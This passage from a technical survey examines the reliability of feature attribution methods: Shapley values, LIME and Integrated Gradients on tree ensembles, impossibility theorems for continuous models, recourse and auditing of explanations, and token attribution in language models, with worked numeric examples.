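The inputs (5, 3.4) and (5, 3.3), for which TreeIG gave opposite explanations, are in the same cell and get the same Shapley values. These values can still jump where the output does not. If x₁ is 2 and x₂ rises from 1.9 to 2.1, the output stays at 0, but the values change from −1.25 for each feature to −3.75 for x₁ and 1.25 for x₂. This is reasonable because x₁ is now the only feature keeping the output from being 10. Tabular LIME's explanations are also constant within cells, but its cell borders are the quartiles of the data and may be unrelated to the model.

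### Binning age in a frozen forest

Patel (2026), in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, tested how LIME and Shapley values respond when a model's steps get coarser. Patel trained a random forest of 200 trees to predict whether people in a 1994 US census extract earned more than $50,000, and then froze it. Before each age reached the forest, Patel replaced it with the midpoint of its bin, using 3, 5 or 10 bins with either equal widths or equal numbers of people. In each condition, Patel applied LIME and KernelSHAP, which estimates marginal Shapley values by sampling, to the same 120 people. Patel turned off LIME's own binning, so its coefficients were slopes.

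Both methods give slightly different answers each time they run. Patel measured this noise by rerunning them on the original ages, and compared it with the change that binning caused in the score for age. These are the medians for bins of equal width:

| Bins | Change in Shapley value | Change as a multiple of noise, KernelSHAP | Change as a multiple of noise, LIME | Predicted classes that changed |
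|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.0215 | 59 | 3.2 | 5.8% |
| 5 | 0.0033 | 9.1 | 0.59 | 1.7% |
| 10 | 0.0012 | 3.4 | 0.06 | 0.8% |

The change from binning exceeded the noise in all six conditions for KernelSHAP but in only two for LIME, both with three bins. KernelSHAP's changes are large multiples of its noise partly because that noise is tiny. A multiple of 59 corresponds to about two percentage points of probability. The ranking of the features hardly changed, and the median overlap between the top three features before and after binning was three out of three in every condition.

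These results are weak evidence that Shapley values are unstable. Patel proves that binning age before it enters the forest gives exactly the same KernelSHAP values as explaining the original forest with binned ages in both the input and the background data. Using three bins changed ages by 6.4 years on average, so the Shapley values should be expected to change too. The results are better evidence that a lender cannot check explanations by checking accuracy. The forest's accuracy on new data, measured by the area under the ROC curve, fell from 0.9138 to 0.9097 at worst. Yet between 45% and 94% of people, depending on the condition, kept their predicted class while their Shapley value for age changed by more than noise would normally produce.

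Patel gives three possible reasons for LIME's weaker response. First, Shapley values have to add up to the output minus the average output, while LIME's intercept can absorb a change in the output. Second, LIME's straight line may smooth over the steps. Third, its higher noise may hide a real effect. The experiment cannot separate these, but the loan example shows how strong the smoothing can be. If the lender lowers the cutoff from 50 to 47, the model approves the applicant with 48 thousand, but the fitted slope for h = 10 only rises from 0.072 to 0.074. If the share of approved applicants rises from 70% to 75%, the Shapley value goes from −0.7 to +0.25. LIME's steadiness is a fault here, because the decision changed. Patel's users could not have seen the problem in LIME's measure of fit either, since its median stayed between 0.543 and 0.545 in all conditions.

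### Ranking features by their scores

Many users want only a ranking of the features. Researchers often test a ranking by adding features in order from the top, which should raise the output quickly (insertion), and by removing them in the same order, which should lower it quickly (deletion). Li and colleagues connect the two tests to a single goal, which is to find the set S that maximizes

½ · [v(S) − v(all features not in S)]

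The paper proves a limit on every attribution method that is linear in the model, including Shapley values. With more than three features, there are always two sets for which the scores are no better than a random guess at telling which set does better on this goal. This happens because the scores lose too much information. Ten features have 1,024 sets, each with its own v(S), but only ten scores, so two models can have identical scores and opposite answers about which set is better. This is a worst-case result about some pair of sets and some pair of models. It does not show that Shapley rankings are usually no better than chance, although the paper's summary could give that impression.

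Their alternative, TreeGrad-Ranker, uses a gradient that does exist for trees. It gives each feature i a probability zᵢ of being known and takes the expected value of v(S) when S is drawn with those probabilities. This expectation is a smooth function of the probabilities, even though the tree is a step function of the features. In the cell of the two-split tree where the output is 10, it equals 2.5(1 + z₁)(1 + z₂). Its derivative with respect to z₁ is 2.5(1 + z₂), and averaging this while both probabilities rise together from 0 to 1 gives 3.75, the Shapley value. Shapley values are therefore Integrated Gradients applied to these probabilities. TreeGrad-Ranker starts with every probability at ½, follows the gradient to increase the goal, and scores each feature by its average gradient along the way. These scores are no longer linear in the model, so the proof does not apply to them.

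Li and colleagues presented the method at ICLR 2026 and tested it against Shapley values and several related methods on nine datasets, with 200 inputs for each tree. The abstract reports significantly better results on both insertion and deletion, but the results section claims a clear advantage only on insertion and describes deletion as "competitive". The paper shows the results as curves, without a table of scores. The method optimizes something very close to what the test measures, so an advantage is unsurprising. The boosted ensembles had only five trees each, so it is unclear how much of the gain would carry over to ensembles with hundreds. Because the method uses the path-dependent v(S), its rankings can differ between two trees that compute the same function. *Accurate Estimation of Feature Importance Faithfulness for Tree Models* builds a ranking on a different measure of faithfulness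 and reports results comparable to SHAP's.

The paper's numerical findings may matter more in practice. Linear TreeShap, one of the fastest algorithms for exact Shapley values on trees, accumulates rounding errors as trees get deeper. Li and colleagues found that its errors were up to 10¹⁵ times larger than those of their own algorithm, which is equally fast in theory.

### Two nearly identical applicants

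One objection to tree models in credit scoring is that a lender cannot give two nearly identical applicants a sensible reason for different outcomes. Suppose two applicants differ only in income, earning 49.9 and 50.1 thousand. The model with a cutoff at 50 refuses the first and approves the second, and their Shapley values for income are −0.7 and +0.3. These values suggest that income counted heavily against one person and in favor of the other, although their incomes differ by only 0.2 thousand.

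The usual reply is that real ensembles combine many trees, which makes each jump small. If 500 trees each have one income threshold, spread evenly between 45 and 55 thousand, about ten thresholds lie between the two applicants. The average output differs by 0.02, and so do the Shapley values. Results from Patel's forest support this reply, since moving ages by an average of 6.4 years changed the median person's predicted probability by only about half a percentage point.

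But the reply works only if the thresholds are spread out. If past loan officers applied a strict rule at 50 thousand, most trees will split there. With 400 of the 500 thresholds at 50 thousand, the average output jumps by 0.8, and adding more trees in the same proportions does not reduce the jump. Averaging also smooths only the score. A lender who approves every score above 0.5 reintroduces a jump in the decision, as would happen with a logistic regression. The objection therefore applies to any yes-or-no decision based on a score and is a weak reason to avoid trees in particular. These two applicants also have a sensible explanation, which is that the cutoff is 50 thousand and only one of them reached it. Comparing their paths through the trees leaf by leaf would find it.

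## What has been proved about feature attributions, even for continuous models

Several proofs show that feature attributions can be unreliable even when a model has none of the jumps found in tree models. The methods that fail on tree models can also give misleading results on a continuous model with only one feature and no steep slopes.

### Equal attributions, opposite slopes

Suppose two models each take one feature x between 0 and 1, the baseline is x = 0, and a person has x = 1. The steady model outputs x. The peaked model rises in a straight line from 0 to 1.5 at x = 0.5, then falls in a straight line to 1 at x = 1. Both models are continuous and go from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the person's input, so by completeness, SHAP and Integrated Gradients both give x an attribution of 1 in each model. But at x = 1 the slope is +1 in the steady model and −1 in the peaked one. If the person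 lowers x to 0.9, the steady model's output falls to 0.9 and the peaked model's output rises to 1.1.

Other shapes give other combinations:

| Model | Attribution of x | Slope just below x = 1 | Change in output if x falls to 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady rise from 0 to 1 | 1 | +1 | −0.1 |
| Rise to 1.5 at the midpoint, then fall to 1 | 1 | −1 | +0.1 |
| Rise to 1 at the midpoint, then flat | 1 | 0 | 0 |
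| Rise to 0.5 at the midpoint, then fall to 0 | 0 | −1 | +0.1 |

So a feature with a score of 1 may have no effect nearby, and a feature with a score of 0 may have an effect. Scores can also fail to match local effects in models without corners. The curve 4x − 3x² is smooth everywhere and also goes from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1, but its slope at x = 1 is −2.

### The theorem and its premises

Bilodeau and colleagues proved a general theorem about using a feature attribution to infer how a model behaves near an input, for example whether the output rises with a certain feature. The theorem has four premises.

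The attribution method must be complete. With a single feature, completeness alone makes the attribution equal the output minus the baseline output, so it cannot also convey information about the slope.

The method must also be linear, meaning that the attribution for a sum of models is the sum of their attributions. Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025), in *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, consider methods that are complete and give 0 to any feature the model does not use. If a model uses only one feature, such a method must give that feature the whole difference in output. If a model is a sum of functions that each use a different feature, linearity means that each feature gets the whole difference in its own function's output, so every feature can have its own hidden peak.

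The baseline must lie outside the neighborhood. If the baseline in the example moves from 0 to 0.9, the attribution becomes f(1) − f(0.9), which is +0.1 for the steady model and −0.1 for the peaked one. The attribution now distinguishes the two models, but only because it compares two nearby outputs. SHAP's baseline is usually a whole dataset, most of which is far from any one person.

Finally, the class of possible models must include piecewise linear functions, which can have any slope near the input and compensate for it elsewhere. ReLU networks meet this condition, but purely linear models do not.

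Under these premises, no test based on the attribution is guaranteed to beat guessing, because the steady model and the peaked one have the same attribution. Suppose a test answers "rising" with probability p whenever the attribution is 1. It is right with probability p on the steady model and 1 − p on the peaked one, and these add up to 1, as they would for a coin toss. In general, the theorem caps the sum of a test's sensitivity and specificity at 1, with each measured on the models where the test does worst.

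The theorem does not cover the plain gradient because the gradient is not complete. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the gradient gives the right answer for small enough changes, but how small depends on the model. In the peaked model, the slope of −1 correctly implies that lowering x raises the output, but only for reductions of less than 2/3, because the output is back at 1 when x = 1/3. As with the Taylor estimate, the gradient does not show where that range ends.

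### Polynomials and trained networks

Bilodeau and colleagues also analyzed polynomials of the form axⁿ − x, which look less contrived than the peaked model, and found that the attribution has the wrong sign 25% to 50% of the time. For x² − x, with a baseline of 0 and inputs spread evenly from 0 to 1, the attribution is also x² − x, which is negative at every input between 0 and 1. The slope is 2x − 1, which is positive above ½, so the attribution has the wrong sign for half of the inputs. For x³ − x, the slope turns positive at about 0.58, so the sign is wrong for 42% of the inputs.

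They then ran experiments on five tabular and three image datasets, with ten neural networks for each. One task was recourse, where a user wants to know which way to change a feature to get a better output. The other was to detect whether a model relies on a spurious feature, one that should be irrelevant. SHAP and Integrated Gradients often did little better than guessing. These results matter more to practitioners than the theorem does, because the networks were trained in the ordinary way.

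The failures should shrink as a model gets closer to linear, and Taimeskhanov and Garreau quantify this. They consider methods that are complete and linear, give unused features 0, and don't react too strongly to small changes in the model. For a smooth model, any such method returns the slope times the distance from the baseline, plus an error that is at most proportional to the model's largest curvature. With one feature, if the slope changes by at most β per unit and the baseline is D away, the slope at the input differs from the average slope along the way by at most βD/2. An attribution of 1 at a distance of 1 therefore guarantees a rising output only if β is below 2. For 4x − 3x², β is 6, which is too large. With a baseline closer to the input, the guarantee would hold for more curvature.

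Taimeskhanov and Garreau conclude that the usual requirements are too restrictive and propose dropping completeness while keeping linearity. The first method they derive scores each feature by fixing its value and averaging the model's output over all values of the other features. With only one feature, the score is the model's output, which is 1 for both the steady and the peaked model, so dropping completeness is not enough by itself to distinguish them.

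### Recourse and similar advice for similar people

Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven (2022), in *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust*, prove an impossibility result that covers every attribution method, complete or not. An attribution provides recourse if it points toward some input that the person can reach and that gives a good enough outcome. It may point in any direction that works, and its length does not matter. A method is robust if its attributions change continuously with the input, so that similar people get similar advice. Under mild conditions on how one measures a good outcome, there is always a continuous model for which no attribution method is robust and also provides recourse.

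The function f(x) = x² illustrates the proof. Suppose the model accepts anyone with x² of at least 1, and people can change x by at most 1. Someone at 0.1 can reach 1, which is 0.9 away, but not −1, which is 1.1away, so their explanation must be positive to point them right. Someone at −0.1 has to go left, so their explanation must be negative. The same holds however close the two people are to 0, so a continuous explanation must be 0 at x = 0. But a person at 0 does have recourse, since they can reach both 1 and −1, and an explanation of 0 gives no direction in which to move.

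Letting people change x by a larger amount does not solve the problem. If they can change it by up to 1.5, everyone between −0.5 and 0.5 can get recourse by moving in either direction. But the explanation still has to switch from pointing left to pointing right somewhere in that range, and at that point it is 0 even though a person there has recourse.

SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over random noise around the input, gives 2x for this model. This attribution is continuous, but it fails at 0. Fokkema and colleagues found the same failure in a less artificial setting, where a model accepts a profile picture if the squared difference between the average brightness of the person and that of the background is large enough. For one rejected picture, the gradient methods scored every pixel 0, one version of LIME gave all pixels a large positive score, and SHAP gave them all a tiny negative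 one. None of these scores helped to get the picture accepted, because brightening or darkening the whole picture does not change the contrast, while darkening only the background would have worked.

Counterfactual explanations provide recourse by giving the person a changed input with a better outcome, so on some models they cannot be continuous. For example, if a model accepts people outside a circle and rejects those inside, two people just left and right of the center get counterfactuals on opposite sides of the circle.

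How much this matters depends on what robustness is for. In the x² example, people at 0.01 and −0.01 get opposite advice, but the advice is correct for each. Fokkema and colleagues say that recourse should take priority over robustness when the two conflict. But they warn against dismissing the problem on the grounds that the explanation jumps only at isolated points, because everyone close to such a point has a near neighbor who gets very different advice.

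They also describe models that avoid the conflict. If the set of accepted inputs is convex (it contains the straight line between any two of its points), each person has a single nearest accepted input, which changes continuously with the person's own input. Linear classifiers meet this condition, but few complex models would. The x² model fails it because its accepted inputs lie in two separate pieces.

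A more practical option is to give people all the directions that work. With a reach of 1.5, that means left for people below −0.5, right for those above 0.5, and both for those in between. Someone who moves above 0.5 loses the option of going left, but nobody's advice reverses. With dozens of features, though, such a set is hard to list and harder to communicate. Another option is to describe the change using a more abstract feature. "Increase the contrast" is valid advice for every rejected picture, although the person still has to work out how to do it.

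### Checking explanations from outside

These results all assume that the explanation is honest. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg studied what it takes to detect a dishonest one. Their auditor sees the model's decision and explanation for each person in a random sample. Each explanation is again a region around the person and a simple rule for that region. The auditor cannot run the model on other inputs, and wants to estimate the share of people whose rule is wrong too often within its region.

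Checking a rule requires other people from the sample who fall inside its region. If the smallest region contains a share λ of the population, the necessary sample grows roughly in proportion to 1/λ. The proof gives a method that succeeds with a sample of about

1/ε₂² + 1/(λγ²ε₁²)

up to logarithmic factors, where γ is the error rate the auditor tolerates in a single explanation and ε₁ and ε₂ set the precision of the estimate. A matching lower bound shows that the dependence on λ is essentially unavoidable in the worst case.

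Local explanations tend to apply only to tiny regions. In one of Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg's examples, the data lie on three spheres of nearly equal size around the same center, and the model accepts the inner and outer spheres but rejects the middle one. For any linear rule on a ball around a point of the outer sphere, either the rule is wrong for at least a sixth of the data in the ball, or the ball contains at most 3^(1−d) of all the data, where d is the number of features. That limit is one record in 19,683 with 10 features and one in 1.2 billion with 20. This holds even if the model's score is a smooth function of the distance from the center. Real tables are often less extreme than this example. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg expect auditing to be feasible with few features for Anchors, a method that returns a box around the input and tries to make it as large as possible.

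They conclude that an auditor needs more access to the model. *ExpProof* (Yadav, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) offers a cryptographic alternative for lenders who want to keep their models secret. The lender first publishes a commitment, a string that binds it to one model without revealing the model's weights. It then attaches a zero-knowledge proof to each explanation, showing that it ran LIME correctly on that model. The customer contributes to the random numbers LIME uses, so the lender cannot choose a sample that suits it. For neural networks and standard LIME, producing a proof took at most 1.5 minutes and checking one took 0.12 seconds.

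This prevents invented explanations, but a correctly computed explanation can still be useless. The lender could prove that LIME's slope for the applicant with 48 thousand is 0 in a narrow window, and the applicant would still not understand the decision. Yadav and colleagues recognize this problem and include a variant, BorderLIME, that first looks for the closest input it can find with a different decision and runs LIME there instead.

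### What a recipient learns from an explanation

Günther and colleagues studied explanations that are honest and computed exactly. They call an explanation informative if it reduces the complexity of the set of models that could have produced the prediction. They measure this with Rademacher complexity, which is how well the models in a set can fit random labels on n data points.

Counting the models that an explanation rules out would overstate how informative it is. A tree's gradient of 0 at an income of 48 thousand rules out trees that split at exactly 48 thousand. The remaining trees can still do anything at any other income, so the set of possible models is just as complex as before.

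Günther and colleagues prove that the gradient is uninformative even for some continuous models, namely those that follow a straight line except for tiny, steep wiggles. Such a model is almost linear at any scale a user would care about, but its gradient at x may reflect only a wiggle.

SHAP uses outputs from much more of the input space, but it is also uninformative if the recipient knows only that the model is a tree. The SHAP values at x depend on the average output and on the outputs at inputs that share at least one feature value with x. A deep enough tree can match all of these and still fit any finite sample elsewhere. SHAP becomes informative when the recipient knows a limit on the depth, because a tree with a limited number of leaves cannot match these values and also fit every finite sample. It is unclear how much this helps in practice. The proof for trees of depth K uses at least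 2^K data points, and an ensemble of 100 trees of depth 3 is equivalent to a single tree of depth up to 300. The definition of informative also counts any reduction in complexity, however slight, and the paper leaves measuring its size to future work.

A feature attribution can be correct and still be "uninformative". For a model that adds up separate functions of its features, the SHAP value of a feature is that function's value minus its average, which is as good a score as one could ask for. Yet Günther and colleagues prove that SHAP is uninformative for these models too if each function can be an arbitrarily deep tree. An applicant who learns that income lowered their score by 0.7 has learned something about their own case, but not how the model would treat them at another income. Günther and colleagues consider the objection that a local explanation need only concern one decision, and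 reply that one can judge an explanation method only by looking across many inputs. Their reply seems right for a regulator but less convincing for the applicant.

The remedies in the paper add information to the explanation. A gradient becomes informative if the recipient knows a bound on the model's slopes and the provider guarantees that the gradient changes slowly within a stated distance of the input. For rich model classes, a counterfactual is uninformative if it is just some input with a different decision, but informative if it is guaranteed to be the nearest one. An applicant with an income of 48 thousand who hears that 52 thousand would be enough cannot tell what happens at 51 thousand. If they hear that the nearest income with a different decision is 50 thousand, they know that any income in between would also lead to a refusal. Practical algorithms seldom guarantee that the counterfactual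 they return is the nearest one.

Günther and colleagues doubt that current methods are suitable for the European Union's AI Act, which gives people a right to an explanation of some automated decisions. This is a view about what the law should require, and a court might accept less.

### Worst cases and ordinary models

The usual objection to these results is that they describe the worst case. This is a fair point about the proofs, since showing that some model defeats every test does not show that a lender's model does. *Don't trust your eyes* (2023) discusses the same objection to its own theorems about feature visualizations, which are synthetic images meant to show what part of a network responds to. Its counterexamples are simple functions that training could easily produce, but how often training produces them is an open problem. For attributions, the polynomials and the experiments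 with trained networks weaken the objection, though neither gives a failure rate for models in general.

The peaked model has only two linear pieces, so the theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues is not limited to complex models, though some defenders describe it that way. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023), for example, calls it a result about models with many linear pieces, and contrasts it with an impossibility result of the paper's own for simple functions with one group of correlated features. The paper proposes scoring groups of features instead of single ones, but this would not help with the peaked model, which has only one feature.

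Correlated features cause a separate problem, regardless of the model's shape, because equally good models can rank them differently. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no ranking can then be at once faithful to each model, stable across the models and complete, meaning that it ranks every pair of features. The proof takes four lines, and the paper includes a computer-checked version.

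### Querying the model directly

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then running the model to find out. For the steady and peaked models, two runs are enough, one at x = 1 and one at x = 0.9. A broader question, such as how often a change within some neighborhood raises the output, takes more runs. They prove that repeated queries give a reliable test and work through an example that needs about 20,000. Hoeffding's inequality gives a number of the same order. Estimating a share to within one percentage point with 95% confidence takes at most ln(40)/(2 × 0.01²) ≈ 18,400 random queries, regardless of the number of features or the smoothness of the model. At a millisecond per query, that is under 20 seconds.

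*Feature Responsiveness Scores* (Cheon, Friedler and Ustun, 2024) applies this idea to credit. A feature's score is the share of allowed changes to that feature alone that would get the applicant approved. One example is a 24-year-old with three loans and no guarantor. The model would approve this person with two loans or none, but not with one, so the number of loans scores 2/3. Adding a guarantor always leads to approval, so that feature scores 1. Age scores 0 because the applicant cannot change it.

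They compared these scores with SHAP and LIME on three credit datasets. For each refused applicant they listed the four features with the highest scores, as a US lender might in a refusal letter, and checked whether changing any one of them could lead to approval. These are percentages of refused applicants:

| Dataset | Model | Some single feature would work | SHAP's list includes one | LIME's list includes one |
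|---|---|---|---|---|
| FICO home equity | Logistic regression | 41.0 | 22.7 | 7.3 |
| FICO home equity | XGBoost | 25.3 | 17.7 | 6.8 |
| German credit | Logistic regression | 74.2 | 0.0 | 8.3 |
| German credit | XGBoost | 68.2 | 0.9 | 0.0 |
| Give Me Some Credit | Logistic regression | 72.4 | 53.2 | 34.5 |
| Give Me Some Credit | XGBoost | 76.0 | 56.7 | 58.2 |

Responsiveness scores match the third column by construction because they come from trying every allowed change. The rows for logistic regression are the most instructive because that model is smooth and each feature always pushes its score in one direction, so neither jumps nor hidden peaks can explain the poor results. Applicants needed to know which changes would alter their outcome, and SHAP and LIME don't measure that. They often listed features that people cannot change, such as age, or cannot change by enough. Restricting SHAP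 to changeable features raised its figure for logistic regression on the German data from 0 to 34.9%, still less than half of what was possible.

Applicants who know which features to change can still be rejected if they don't know how far to change them. In a version of the test with continuous features, Cheon and colleagues found an applicant who was using 99% of their available credit. The XGBoost model would approve them if they reduced this to below 50.4% or to between 65.1% and 67.7%, so reducing it to 66% would work but reducing it further to 55% would not. For another applicant, with a monthly income of 4,100, the only change in income that would lead to approval was a decrease of at least 581.

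Direct queries can miss such narrow ranges. If 20 values are drawn at random between 0 and 99%, there is a 59% probability that none falls between 65.1% and 67.7%. With 500 values, the number that Cheon and colleagues used for each feature, that probability is about one in 600,000. Changes to several features at once are much harder to cover. On the FICO data, 36.8% of the people whom the logistic regression refused needed to change two or more features together. Trying every combination of ten values for each of 20 features would take 10²⁰ runs, so a search can test only some of them and may miss the change that a particular applicant could have made.

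## Attributing a language model's output to its input tokens

An attribution for a language model usually scores each input token by its effect on one output, such as the logit of the next token. The output varies smoothly with the token embeddings, but the embeddings of any text all come from the model's fixed list. Llama-3.1-8B, for example, has about 128,000 tokens, each embedded as one point in a 4,096-dimensional space. Almost all of that space lies between these points and corresponds to no text.

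The gradient at a token's embedding depends on the model's output at nearby points that don't correspond to any token. Integrated Gradients usually moves all the embeddings at once, so no text can produce the inputs between the baseline and the original. The network still computes an output for these inputs, but it wasn't trained on them, so the output may not be sensible.

### Two models of "not bad"

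Suppose a sentiment model reads phrases made of at most two words, "not" and "bad". Let a be 1 if "not" is present and 0 if it is absent, and let b do the same for "bad". The model outputs 0 for the empty phrase, 0 for "not", −1 for "bad" and +0.5 for "not bad". Two formulas that fit all four phrases are

f(a, b) = −b + 1.5ab

g(a, b) = −b³ + 1.5ab³

They agree on real phrases because 0³ = 0 and 1³ = 1, but they differ in between. On the straight path from the empty phrase to "not bad", a and b both equal t, which runs from 0 to 1. Integrated Gradients gives "bad" the integral of the derivative with respect to b:

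under f: ∫₀¹ (−1 + 1.5t) dt = −0.25

under g: ∫₀¹ (−3t² + 4.5t³) dt = +0.125

The word "not" gets 0.75 under f and 0.375 under g, and both sets of scores add up to 0.5, as completeness requires. But "bad" gets a negative score under f and a positive one under g, even though the two models give the same output for every possible text. If the exponent 3 is replaced by n, the score for "bad" is −1 + 1.5n/(n + 1), which is 0 at n = 2 and approaches +0.5 as n grows.

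| Score for "bad" in "not bad" | Under f | Under g |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Integrated Gradients from the empty phrase | −0.25 | +0.125 |
| Change in output from adding "bad" to "not" | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Shapley value over the four phrases | −0.25 | −0.25 |

The Shapley value is the average of −1, the effect of "bad" when it is added first, and +0.5, its effect when it is added after "not". The last two rows use only outputs for real phrases, so they must be the same for f and g.

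A trained network gives one output at each point between token embeddings, so its Integrated Gradients scores are well defined. Integrated Gradients also satisfies implementation invariance, meaning that two networks get the same scores if their outputs are equal at every point in the embedding space. Two networks that respond identically to every text ever written could still get opposite explanations, because their outputs may differ between token embeddings.

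### Paths that stay close to words

An early fix was to bend the path toward real words. *Discretized Integrated Gradients for Explaining Language Models* (Sanyal and Ren, 2021) starts at the input word and picks an anchor word from its nearest neighbors in the vocabulary. It then adjusts the anchor so that each coordinate lies between the input word's and the baseline's, and repeats the search from the anchor. The adjustment moves the point off the anchor, so the path passes near words but not exactly through them. On film-review sentences, the average distance from the path to the nearest word fell by 34% to 43% across three small language models.

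The attributions also improved. With DistilBERT, one of the three models, blanking out the top-scoring 20% of words lowered the log-probability of the predicted class by 1.26, compared with 0.95 for ordinary Integrated Gradients. Whether staying close to words caused the improvement is less clear. Across nine combinations of model and dataset, the correlation between distance from words and this log-probability measure averaged only 0.32 and ranged from −0.68 to 1.00. On longer reviews from IMDb, anchors drawn at random from the whole vocabulary gave about 90% of the improvement.

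The reasoning behind the repair also has a gap, because a gradient can be misleading even at a real word, as the different gradients of f and g at "not bad" show. Each word in a sentence also moves to its own anchor, so the anchors together rarely make a sensible sentence. Sanyal and Ren acknowledge that their method does little to ensure that they do.

*Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients* (Sinha Roy and Kundu, 2024) places points evenly along the straight line and looks for an anchor word near each one. Its baseline is the mask token, which BERT-style models learn to fill in during training, instead of Sanyal and Ren's padding token. With DistilBERT on the film-review sentences, the drop in log-probability grew to 1.65. Because the method changes both the path and the baseline, the result doesn't show which change helped.

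Their attributions are still far from satisfying completeness. The median error was between 15% and 31% of the difference in output, depending on the model and task, compared with 30% to 110% for the 2021 method. (Sanyal and Ren had reported an error of about 5% for DistilBERT on the same sentences, where Sinha Roy and Kundu found 33%.) The error arises because the method multiplies the gradient at one point by the whole step to the next, and the steps between words are long. Running the model at both ends of each step and subtracting the outputs would remove both the error and the need for a gradient.

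### A baseline that the model knows

Most language models are not trained with a token that represents missing information, so their output for a padding token or a zero embedding may be meaningless. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail et al., 2026) avoids this problem with Steerling-8B, a diffusion language model. Training replaces a random share of the tokens, from none to all, with a mask token, and the model learns to restore them, so it also learns to treat the mask as missing information.

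They use the mask embedding as the baseline for Integrated Gradients, and describe the integration as running "along a path of states the model was trained on". Only the two ends of the path fit that description, because during training each position holds either a mask or a real token, never a mixture. In the "not bad" example, training with masks would cover the four combinations in which a and b are 0 or 1, where f and g agree, but not a = b = ½, where f is −0.125 and g is −0.031. Using a baseline the model was trained on makes the total difference in output meaningful, but how that difference is split between the tokens still depends on inputs the model was not trained on.

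If only one token moves from the mask to its real embedding while the others stay fixed, the path doesn't affect that token's score. By completeness, the score equals the change in output from masking the token, which for "bad" is 0.5 under both f and g. The formula for Steerling-8B gives the path of a single token but doesn't specify whether the others move too. If they don't, two runs of the model give the same answer as the integral. Madsen and colleagues define input attribution this way earlier in their paper, as the change in the logit when a mask replaces the token. They also require that a model's training cover any changed input used to explain it, a condition that direct masking meets but the straight path does not.

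*Temporally-Resolved Token Attribution Reveals the Generation Dynamics of Diffusion Language Models* (2026) applies a mask baseline inside such models, interpolating between a layer's activations with the prompt present and its activations with the prompt replaced by masks. Both endpoints come from the kinds of input the model was trained on, but again the points between them may not correspond to any such input.

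### Deleting and replacing tokens

Deleting "not" from "not bad" leaves an ordinary phrase, but deleting most of a film review leaves a string of words that nobody would write. The model's response may then reflect the strangeness of the text more than the importance of the deleted tokens. Replacing the tokens instead keeps the length the same, but the new words have effects of their own.

Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *ICE*, measured how much this choice matters when researchers test an attribution. They kept the 20% of tokens with the highest scores and either deleted the rest or replaced them with tokens from other examples. They then calculated how much of the original signal survived:

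retained share = (score of changed text − score of empty text) / (score of full text − score of empty text)

In an example from Basu and Chakraborty, a model gives "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie" a positive score of 0.78 and an empty text 0.50, a difference of 0.28. An attribution picks out "gorgeous" and "seductive". Deleting the other words lowers the score to 0.72, which retains 79% of that difference (0.22/0.28). Replacing them instead produces "gorgeous a seductive an", which scores 0.61 and retains 39%. Basu and Chakraborty present replacement as the more natural method, but neither method produces a phrase anyone would write.

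To tell whether a retained share is good, they compared it with the shares for 50 random token sets of the same size. The win rate is the percentage of these random sets that the attribution beats. They calculated win rates for seven models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on four English datasets, using attributions based on attention (the weights with which a model combines information from different tokens) and on gradients.

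For the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 on a task about whether one sentence implies another, attention's win rate was 86.4% with deletion and 42.6% with replacement. The gradient's win rate hardly changed, from 83.7% to 83.4%. A researcher would therefore slightly prefer attention after testing with deletion alone, but reject it after testing with replacement alone. Switching between the two methods moved attention's win rate across 55%, the level that Basu and Chakraborty treat as positive evidence, in only 5 of 28 comparisons. Win rates were usually higher with deletion on short texts and with replacement on long reviews.

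With deletion, 18 of the 56 combinations of model, dataset and attribution had win rates below 50%. Basu and Chakraborty describe these as worse than random, but nine were between 45% and 50% and are more fairly described as no better than random. Fourteen of the 18 used gradient attribution, which therefore failed to beat random tokens in half of its 28 combinations. Looking at the highlighted words is a poor way to catch such failures, because win rates on the sentence-implication task had no detectable correlation with how well an attribution matched the words that people had marked as important.

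A more careful form of replacement uses the model's own expectations. Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, compare the probability of a response with its average probability over all the tokens w that could stand in the same place:

score = log [ P(response given prompt) / Σ P(w given the rest of the prompt) · P(response given prompt with w) ]

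Suppose a prompt contains "the film was not bad", and the response "I liked it" has a probability of 0.8. Given the rest of the prompt, the model assigns probabilities of 0.5 to "good", 0.3 to "bad" and 0.2 to "long" as the last word of the phrase. If the response has a probability of 0.1 with "good" and 0.4 with "long", its weighted average probability is 0.05 + 0.24 + 0.08 = 0.37, and "bad" scores log(0.8/0.37) ≈ 0.77. The calculation uses no derivatives and gives little weight to replacements with low probability under the model.

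This score measures what a token adds beyond the rest of the prompt. If the other words make a token easy to guess, it scores close to 0 even when its meaning is essential to the response. The replacements aren't always natural. In one test, a small Llama model gave a muddled answer to a prompt that began with "Passage", and it assigned "entence" a higher probability than "age" after "Pass". Changing the word to "Passentence" produced a coherent answer. An exact calculation also requires running the model for every token in the vocabulary at every position. Shilpika and colleagues tested only eight models, all with fewer than 2 billion parameters, on seven prompts.

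### How much text a test keeps

Some tests use the size of the scores as well as their order. They keep each token with a probability equal to its score and set the embeddings of the rest to zero. One version measures how well the kept tokens preserve the model's output, and the other removes the high-scoring tokens and measures how much the output changes.

Huang and Chan (2026) point out in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* that an attribution with higher scores overall keeps more of the text, which helps it in the first version whether or not it identifies the right tokens. On IMDb reviews with Llama-3.1-8B, random scores kept about 80 words and Integrated Gradients kept about 18. Random scores did better in the first version (0.132 against 0.089).

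Huang and Chan's correction raises every score to a power α, chosen so that the average equals a target π. For example, squaring scores of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 gives 0.81, 0.25 and 0.01, which lowers the average from 0.5 to 0.36. Every attribution then keeps the same expected share of the text. Huang and Chan repeat the test for targets from 5% to 95%.

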